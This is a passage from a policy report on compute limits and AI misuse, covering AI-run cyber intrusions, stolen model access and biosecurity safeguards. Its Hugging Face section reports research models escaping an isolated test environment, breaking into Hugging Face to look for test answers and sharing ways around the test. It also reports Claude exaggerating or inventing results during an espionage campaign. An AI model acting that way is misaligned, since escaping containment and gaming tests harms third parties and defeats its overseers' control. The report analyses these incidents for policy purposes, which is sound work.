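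| 90% | 25 months | 15 months |

These delays depend on the follower being unable to make up for lost compute by copying more from the leader or finding better algorithms of its own. Even so, limiting an open-weight developer's compute compares well with capping users, because it delays everyone who is waiting for the model, including attackers who run it on hardware that no regulator can see. The limit has no effect on that model once it is published.

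### Whether the delay is worth having

Lennart Heim, who helped develop the diffusion model and is one of the main proponents of compute governance, has described it as temporary. In a 2023 interview, he said that it "buys us a couple of more years" (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*). Training a leading model then took more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months, and he thought that probably fewer than 30 organisations were doing it. A regulator could deal with that many, especially through the cloud companies that rented them the chips.

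Wiblin worried that better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models at home. The published summary of the interview suggests that this might be a decade or two away, and that tracking every risky collection of chips would by then be impractical and invasive. Open models shorten the period in which such tracking can help prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only enough compute to run a model. They do not eliminate that period, since somebody still has to train each new model on a large cluster.

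Heim proposes defence as the response to what comes afterwards. Governments and large companies should have better models than criminals, and could use them to detect and stop attacks. The performance effect supports this, as long as the leaders keep spending more.

However, a better model does not always help the defender. Pilz and colleagues note that some technologies favour the attacker, and that performance can reach a ceiling where further improvement no longer makes a model more useful. Once a cheap open model can reliably break into a badly protected network, a much better model helps the network's owner only if somebody uses it to fix the weaknesses. Leaders could still run more copies of their models, but would have to deploy them for the victims who need them most.

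In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, puts more weight on preparation. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can keep watching the largest clusters, because there will always be a frontier. A government that wants to stop terrorists from hacking a power grid has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

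Toner therefore thinks governments should treat the gap between closed and open models as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which they can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. She does not think they should try to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. For cybersecurity, her suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer.

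The buffer is already short. Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software can take weeks, so four to seven months could be enough to make real progress, but replacing old equipment in hospitals or water companies usually takes years. Toner accepts that the necessary changes may prove too hard to make in time, and that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. If AI advances very quickly, she is pessimistic about society's chances.

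Competition between closed developers can also shorten defenders' head start. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could prepare, but within a month GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, almost as often as Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' advantage was disappearing faster than expected. This was less serious than an open release, because OpenAI could still monitor its customers and ban them.

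Other writers question whether slowing open models is worth the drawbacks. AISI, which measures the risks of these models, also lists their benefits. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to a model's files. Open models could also help security teams whose requests closed models refuse.

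The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that AI can be misused but warns about the burdens of strict controls. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that people's ability to protect the systems they use matters more than whether adversaries can ever obtain compute. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also favours investment in adaptation, because controls on development become less feasible as the number of developers grows and also hinder beneficial uses. Heim, who supports compute governance, co-wrote that paper, so the two approaches are compatible.

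These arguments are strongest against controls on people who run models. Training a leading model takes large clusters of chips, which are a physical bottleneck much as uranium is for a bomb, but running a published model takes too few chips to create the same bottleneck.

The arguments for open publication are weaker against a short delay. If a developer waits six months to publish a model's weights, researchers and businesses still get most of the benefits later, but a developer that publishes too early cannot take the weights back. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving responsible researchers access in the meantime, which would further reduce the harm from waiting.

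Someone would have to get developers to delay publication, though. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and both Kimi models come from Chinese companies, so an American or British rule about publication would not bind the developers that currently matter most. A Western government that wanted a longer buffer would have to persuade those companies to wait, reduce their access to chips or reach an agreement with China.

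## Recorded intrusions and whose compute they used

AISI could count the tokens an intrusion used because it ran the models itself. After a real intrusion, the victim usually has a log of what the intruder did in its network but cannot count the tokens the intruder used. The model provider can count them but seldom publishes the number. Published accounts more often establish who owned the compute, who could see its use, how the attack was noticed and what ended it.

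### A spying campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

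The attackers got their compute as Anthropic customers, so Anthropic had a record of every request. But the requests were hard to judge because they posed as security testers and each task looked legitimate by itself.

Anthropic did not publish how many tokens the campaign used, but it does say that activity peaked at thousands of requests, at a rate of several a second. Under Anthropic's May 2026 limits, sending three requests a second, or 180 a minute, would take four accounts in the lowest tier or a small part of one Tier 4 account's limit. Money would not have been an obstacle either. If each of the 30 targets had taken 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed for a run on The Last Ones, the campaign would have cost about $2,550 at the price AISI published for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

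AI also removed much of the need for staff. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 intrusions at once. A larger obstacle for the operators was that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so they had to check its claims. A token cap would have added little to that difficulty unless it was very low.

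Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This could mean the volume of requests or a suspicious pattern that continued long enough to become clear. The pattern seems more likely, because Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers (programs that judge whether a request looks like hacking) and starting work on early detection of autonomous attacks. It did not announce lower usage limits.

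The pace and volume of requests still helped the investigators work out how much Claude had done without human help. They also saw far more data going into Claude than text coming out, a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for its operators.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, but the group could have continued with another company's models.

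### What the victim can see

Elastic, which sells search and security software, studied an AI-run intrusion from the victims' side. Its article *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses Amazon's log of activity in its customers' cloud accounts. The intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four accounts. During the burst the title describes, the accounts received almost 400 instructions a second.

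No person could type that fast, so the burst is good evidence of automation, but it's a poor measure of compute. A model can use a few thousand tokens to write a short program that sends hundreds of instructions. It can also read millions of tokens of stolen documents and send only one instruction. Unless the model ran inside one of the victims' accounts, a log of this kind would not show how many tokens the attacker used or who supplied them. Elastic did use the log to build two rules for detecting similar behaviour.

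An attack may also finish before anyone checks a usage report. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes an AI agent's attack on an Amazon decoy server. The attack lasted 12.7 minutes, with an action every eight seconds on average, so a daily token count could have arrived many hours after it ended.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions into real organisations in which attackers used similar automation. They used "agentic frameworks", software that turns an attack into a series of tasks for a model. Security testers use the same kind of software legitimately. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE in September 2026 that it had tracked 26 groups using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than it had tracked in the year before that.

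An attacker's framework can usually work with more than one model, so identifying the framework does not establish whose compute the attacker used. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* reports that one criminal group used Grok, Kimi and Claude against Latin American banks. No single developer could have counted all of the group's tokens, especially if the group ran Kimi on its own hardware.

CrowdStrike provides the best evidence that a limit might nevertheless hurt these attackers. myITforum's *AI-Orchestrated Attacks and the New Reality of Machine-Speed Intrusions* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found even fairly simple AI systems compromised many organisations, and that the main constraint was often the attackers' token budget rather than their engineering skill. This supports Puri's view that compute can limit the scale of an attack. But the report is a second-hand summary without figures, and it compares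 tokens only with skill, so it does not show whether attackers with more tokens could have made use of more victims. Attackers who are short of tokens also have a good reason to steal them.

### Stolen accounts

A meter identifies an account, not the person using it. When somebody steals access to a model, the provider records the tokens under the victim's name and usually bills the victim. The security company Sysdig calls this "LLMjacking", after large language models, and describes an underground market that resells the stolen access. Buyers in that market have no relationship with the provider.

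METR (2026) describes such a theft in unusual detail. In March 2026, somebody stole a key to METR's account with a model developer after one researcher's private application accidentally became public. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of model access, or roughly $29,000 a day. The usage was recorded under METR's account, but the developer bore the cost because it had given METR the credits for free.

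METR does not say what the thief did with the models. At the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, $600,000 would pay for about 3,600 intrusions, but it could equally have paid for ordinary work for people who had bought cheap access.

Such heavy use went unnoticed because METR tests AI models and often uses enormous numbers of tokens. Its staff were used to rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. There was no bill to alert them, and no way at the time to set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR eventually realised that none of its evaluations explained a large increase in usage. It then shut down the compromised machine, replaced the credentials on it and told the developer.

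A spending limit of $1,000 a day would have held the thief to $21,000 over the three weeks, a reduction of more than 96%. That would still pay for 125 intrusions like those on Zero Energy, and METR would have needed an exception whenever it ran a large evaluation. But a spending limit on a key has an advantage over most compute caps because the customer wants it too. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

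Rate limits can also stop cruder thefts. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a case from CrowdStrike in which thieves sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Anthropic's Tier 4 limit of 4,000 requests a minute would have let through 8,000 of them, or about 4%.

Usage limits that rise with a customer's standing make trusted accounts more attractive to thieves. Under Anthropic's May 2026 limits, a stolen Tier 4 account could send up to 333 times as many input tokens a minute as a new Tier 1 account. Some governments want cloud companies to check customers' identities, but this would not solve the problem, because the company would be checking the account's real owner. To detect the theft, it would have to notice that a legitimate customer's account was being used differently.

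### Hijacked gateways and cloud accounts

Finding the thief is harder when a company sends its staff's requests through a gateway, a server that holds the company's keys to several models. The provider may see only one customer, even if hundreds of people use the gateway.

Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three companies' AI systems: a gateway, a system for searching documents and a system for automating workflows. The intruders tried to get keys to AI models from the gateway and the document system, and installed cryptocurrency miners on the gateway and the workflow system. Microsoft reconstructed the intrusions largely from programs starting where they did not belong, rather than from token counts. Its case studies give no figure for the compute the intruders took and no evidence that anyone used it to run an AI attack.

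Some intruders evidently choose to mine cryptocurrency even when they could use a leading AI model. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an intruder who took over a gateway with access to models on Amazon's cloud and used the machine for mining. Mining costs the victim money but does not help anyone attack a third party. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that cloud-focused crime rose by 171%, but that category includes mining and ordinary theft as well as the abuse of language models, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI compute criminals steal.

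Microsoft recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit, instead of sharing a master key. A sudden rise in one team's use would then stand out. This works only for requests that pass through the gateway. A thief who has copied the provider's key can send requests directly to the provider, so the provider needs a limit as well.

An attacker who takes over a whole cloud account can obtain new compute as well as use what is already there. Google described one such case in a September 2026 report. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, an intruder with a leaked credential set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's account, then tried to get more chips. The cloud company could have counted every chip-hour, but it would have recorded them under the victim's name.

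In another case from the same Google report, attackers took over a cloud resource and then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal large numbers of login credentials. SecurityBrief Asia reports that this took less than six hours. A victim who relied on a monthly bill would have found out much too late.

Some victims also have no record of what a thief asked their models to do. Security Buzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin* describes an intruder who used the AI models in a company's Amazon account while the account's log of model requests was switched off. Amazon would presumably still have charged for the tokens, but the company could not have read the requests afterwards to find out whether they were harmless or part of an attack.

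### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model was responsible, and suggests either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, running on its own compute.

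OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

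OpenAI says the models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to reach the internet, but gives no figure. Metering customers' compute would not have covered any of it. OpenAI could have counted the tokens, but it had deliberately let some of the models use far more tokens than its products allow.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the test, and they decided they did not need to stop it. On July 4, heavy activity by the models knocked out an internal software service. After finding that the models had taken control of the service, staff took it offline and fixed the flaw, but they restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Models in the new runs reached the internet the next day. Volume did raise an alarm in this case, but it was the volume of requests to one service rather than of compute. The responders treated the problem mainly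 as a fault in that service.

On July 19, another alert concerned unusual behaviour by accounts connected with the same software. While investigating it, OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face recognised from its own breach. By then, 12 days had passed since the models first reached the internet in those runs. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion sooner, with a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out related warnings from routine alerts. The Decoder reports about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, which is not especially fast. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model.

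When Hugging Face tried to analyse its records of the attack with leading closed models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. A cap on this sort of private computing would have slowed the investigation.

OpenAI says that its usual safeguards, which judge the content of requests and the actions that models propose, would have flagged the activity. A smaller token budget might also have helped, because the longer a model could work on a problem, the more likely it was to join an improvised message board where models shared information about getting around the test. Most of the problems discussed there may have had no honest solution. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board.

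This is fairly good evidence for limiting how long a model can work on a problem without making progress, though the difficulty of the problems may explain part of the effect. Removing the impossible problems might work just as well. A low limit on every problem would defeat the purpose of the test.

Within days, on July 23, American legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models when the government orders it. Unlike a meter for customers, this requirement would cover a developer's own compute. But the bill's duty to report serious incidents excludes those that happen during structured testing, so a developer might not have to report a similar breach.

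### Content, behaviour or volume

These cases allow a rough comparison of how people discovered the misuse.

| Incident | Whose compute | Who could count it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude | Anthropic's, sold to the attackers | Anthropic | A sustained attack pattern, possibly including its volume |
| Theft of METR's key | A model developer's, on METR's account | The developer and METR | A large increase in usage |
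| Hijacked gateway in Microsoft's study | The victim's, plus any model use through stolen keys | The victim and its model providers | Unexpected programs on the server |
| Breach of Hugging Face | OpenAI's | OpenAI | Unusual behaviour in both companies' systems |

Usage volume was clearly the decisive signal only in the theft from METR, where detection took about three weeks. The wider record also suggests that misuse is detected through content and behaviour. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and has since expanded its automated detection to cover more of the behaviour it associates with high-risk users.

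This evidence is skewed because a company that searches for suspicious content will mostly find attackers whose requests look suspicious. It may never find an attacker whose requests all seem innocent, and a jump in volume might be the only clue. Providers therefore have good reason to monitor both content and volume, for instance by examining accounts more closely when their token use rises unexpectedly.

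That approach is better suited to finding bulk theft than a single intrusion. METR took weeks to notice a thief who was using $29,000 of compute a day. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about 0.6% of that daily amount and would hardly have changed METR's daily total.

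## Pathogen design, where a limit on compute does little

An attacker needs roughly twice as many tokens to break into twice as many networks, but needs no extra compute for a pathogen to reach more people, because each infected person can infect others. If every case led to two more and nothing slowed the spread, the twentieth round of infection alone would add more than a million cases.

Puri and others treat pathogen design as the standard counterexample to the idea that limiting compute makes attacks smaller. A single successful attack can do almost all the harm, so the attacker does not have to repeat it.

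A cap could still prevent the attack if the design work took an enormous amount of compute. The best available evidence on this concerns biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or propose new sequences. Researchers use them to develop products such as antibodies and antivenoms. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) compares the training compute of two such tools with a legal threshold. The table gives only orders of magnitude and adds two thresholds for general models.

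| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A protein-design tool from the Nobel laureate David Baker's group | 10^20 |
| AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules | 10^23 |
| US reporting threshold for biological models (2023, since revoked) | 10^23 |
| EU threshold for general models | 10^25 |
| US reporting threshold for other models (2023, since revoked) | 10^26 |

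The protein-design tool took about a thousandth as much compute as AlphaFold 3, but Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting the structures of existing ones. At the chip speed and rental price Sastry and colleagues assumed, 10^20 FLOP would cost about $500.

These figures suggest that a compute cap would be only a small obstacle to someone who had the other things such an attack requires. They do not show that anyone with $500 can design a pathogen, because the compute used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a working pathogen requires much more than a protein.

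### The 10^23 threshold

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The argument for a compute threshold was mostly practical. Rivera opposes compute thresholds but concedes that training compute is much easier to measure than risk, especially when there are no past incidents to learn from. A developer can also estimate the compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. And setting a lower threshold for biological models at least took into account that they might be dangerous at a size that would be tiny for a language model.

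The rule was not very burdensome either. Training with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $520,000 on the same assumptions as before, so most university groups would never have reached the threshold, and a developer that did could presumably afford the cost of reporting.

Critics objected that the threshold covered the wrong models. AlphaFold 3 was just above it, and the protein-design tool was far below. To cover that tool, the government would have had to lower the threshold about a thousandfold, to the compute one data-centre chip can supply in four days. That would also have covered much ordinary academic work.

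In biology, more training compute also does not reliably produce a better model. Rivera cites a public test of how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins. Among the 72 models with published results, one with only a handful of parameters came tenth, ahead of some much larger ones.

Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, pointed out that nobody had established which abilities made a biological model dangerous, so there was no principled way to choose the compute threshold or adjust it as training became more efficient. The essay also argued that anyone planning an attack was unlikely to file a report with the Department of Commerce.

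That last objection is a little unfair, because the rule was meant to let the government know which powerful models existed, and legitimate developers build most of those. But a developer's report would not have identified a malicious user.

Rivera would replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, which apply when a model can do something specific and worrying. This is better in principle, but the tests it requires barely exist, so the US gave up the crude compute threshold before it had a better measure. Developers of language models have many tests to choose from, while the usual measures for biological tools are hard to translate into risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at six universities that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

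### Trials with novices

Before a pathogen designed on a computer can infect anyone, somebody has to obtain the genetic material and other supplies, get access to a suitable laboratory and do the practical work. Designs also often fail, and Rivera notes that researchers usually have to make and test many candidates to find one with the properties they want.

If AI could supply the missing laboratory skill, one of these barriers would become much weaker. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to test whether AI can do this. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial in the field.

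*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals would not explain a poor result.

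Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

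Computer-based tests gave a different result, evidently because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict the laboratory result. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that most of the experts and forecasters had not expected the result and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

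### Whether the risk is overstated

Sceptics had predicted something like this result. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that making a biological weapon takes specialised equipment, expertise and a lot of experimentation, none of which a language model provides. It added that anyone who already had the skill and equipment probably would not need the model. The essay cited a RAND study in which teams planned a hypothetical attack. Teams with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with the internet alone.

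One reply is that the models have improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to make choices at a computer before starting the practical work, and the models often gave them bad advice. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

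The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than the task's overall 16% (12 out of 77). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect future trials to find a larger effect.

This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. It is weaker evidence that novices would now succeed, since nobody has repeated the trial with newer models. The 29 participants who chose correctly may also have been more careful or capable than the others, in which case 41% would be too high an estimate of how the rest would have done with better advice.

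Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience as a safeguard. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but this is their expert judgement rather than an experimental result. The trial is consistent with part of it, because five people completed the core tasks using only the internet.

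Another reply is that novices may be the wrong people to test. METR notes in its post that the trial covered only one kind of threat and that studying whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder. Skilled people have already sought such help. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more potent to study them.

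Anthropic concluded from these cases that state actors of concern carry out significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they routinely get around its access controls. It did not think the cases showed that Claude was about to enable a biological attack. It also found intent hard to establish, because the same request could come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme.

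Automated laboratories might eventually reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The study behind the system did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

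Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security specialists in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The survey measures only what specialists believe, and the surprise over Active Site's trial shows that they can be wrong about this subject. The two camps disagree more about the size of the risk than about policy. Hyperdimensional wanted controls on DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment, and so do many of the people most worried about AI.

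### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biological designs get from a computer into a laboratory mainly as custom-made DNA. Most researchers order this DNA from specialist companies, though some make it on site with a benchtop synthesiser. Companies that screen their orders check each requested sequence against those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. These checks depend little on the size of the order.

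Until recently, American companies decided for themselves whether to screen DNA orders. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

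A new benchtop machine will have to reject any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. This resembles the proposal for AI chips that stop working when their licence lapses, except that the machine would accept or reject each job based on its content. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the duty to every supplier. Bills in both chambers would move towards this, and major American synthesis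 companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote in November.

Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, welcomed the policy but raised other limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States, focuses on one route to a dangerous pathogen, and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has much to do in a short time and may not get the money.

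Foreign suppliers might adopt the American standard anyway. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that, even without a treaty, companies may screen their orders to gain access to the American market. Britain has issued guidance on screening, and the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

Whether screening works depends on the software as well as the number of companies that use it. Rivera describes a study in which several popular tools missed more than 10% of the harmful sequences that AI had redesigned. The developers then updated the tools. Existing software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so Rivera recommends research into predicting what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

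The field's own goals suggest that screening still needs much improvement. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met the first target, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen both. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

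### Access to tools and data

Rivera warns against relying on screening alone, because it comes late in the process. Managed access is an earlier safeguard. The developer keeps a biological design tool on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and decides who may use it and how.

Managed access can include a limit on use. Google DeepMind initially offered AlphaFold 3 through a service that accepted ten submissions a day from each user and restricted the molecules they could model. Scientists complained in an open letter that these limits prevented proper evaluation and would push people to waste time recreating the tool. Researchers had already built an open copy of AlphaFold 2. A daily limit therefore delays users only until somebody publishes an equivalent. A user pursuing a single harmful design might also not need more than ten submissions.

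Most biological design tools come from university groups, which usually publish them openly. These groups could not afford to run a secure service and are poorly placed to judge which applicants are trustworthy. Rivera concluded in 2025 that managed access was not yet appropriate for these tools, mainly because nobody had defined which abilities were dangerous enough to justify it. If more dangerous tools appear, Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host them and give users different levels of access.

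Developers can also leave risky data out of a model's training. Two groups did this with little loss of general performance. But shortly after one of the models was released, other people trained it further on the kind of data its developers had left out. Leaving out data works only if the developer also controls the finished model.

Controls on data might last longer, since anyone who wants to add the missing ability needs the data. A US health research programme already controls access to its participants' genetic records. To see the sensitive records, a researcher must have an institution that accepts responsibility, pass a course and describe each project. A similar system could cover the small amount of pathogen data that is most open to misuse. But vaccine developers need much of the same data, and strict rules would favour well-funded groups that can produce their own.

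These controls remained patchy in 2026. Managed access to biological tools is voluntary and uncommon. Anthropic restricts how its recent general models answer biological questions that could lead to misuse, but it does so voluntarily.

None of these safeguards is reliable by itself, so governments are also preparing to respond to an outbreak. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of a programme that also covers detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and recovering from it. Britain has announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million from government funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Puri doubts that AI will help defenders as much as attackers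 here, since designing a weapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population.

### When a large general model gives the advice

Biological design tools can be small, but the models that Active Site's participants used for advice were among the largest available. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, so a compute cap might restrict its development.

A cap on use would still achieve almost nothing, because advice takes so few tokens. The participants averaged 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or about 900 each. A customer on Anthropic's lowest tier could send that many requests in 18 minutes under the company's May 2026 limits. If each prompt used 5,000 tokens, eight weeks of advice would use 4.5 million tokens and cost about $4 at the price AISI published for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Ten times as many tokens would cost about $40.

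It is also unclear whether more tokens would have helped. Hong and colleagues checked one task and found no clear link between how many tokens participants used and whether they succeeded, though the estimate was imprecise, so a benefit is possible. In AISI's hacking tests, by contrast, a larger token budget reliably took the model further. The model could see the result of each attempt within seconds, while a person in a laboratory may have to wait days to find out whether a step worked.

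A limit on training could do more. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that newer models give much better advice, the quality of the model matters more than how long somebody uses it, and slowing the development of better models would delay that advice. By the estimates given earlier, halving an open-weight developer's training compute would delay it by five to eight months. That is roughly half to three-quarters of the time the White House allowed for its screening policy to take full effect, which was about 11 months.

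Limiting large training runs would be a blunt way to gain time. It would hold back every other use of general models, including medical research, and would not affect specialised tools. If a general model helped somebody use a biological design tool trained with 10^20 FLOP, the limit would restrict the general model but not the tool.

For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, refusing dangerous requests is more precise than limiting compute. Anthropic's report on its five cases says that this will require checking users' identities and institutions, and keeping enough data to detect misuse. The developer can also tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows that the model gives novices substantial help. METR's post notes that a developer loses this option when it cannot withdraw a release, so for an open-weight model the trial would have to come before release. Active Site's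 trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out during its eight weeks in the laboratory.

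## Rules that make developers and cloud providers count compute

A developer who plans to publish a model's files has to test the model first, so somebody must decide before release which models need testing. The European Union and California decide mainly by counting the compute used in training. Other rules, some in force and some proposed, require cloud companies to identify who rents their chips.

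### What crossing a threshold triggers

Three of the main compute thresholds are American, and two of those no longer apply.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Safety testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the government |
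| US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 | 10^26 | Never enforced, now rescinded | Export controls on some models' files |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Published safety reports and incident reports |

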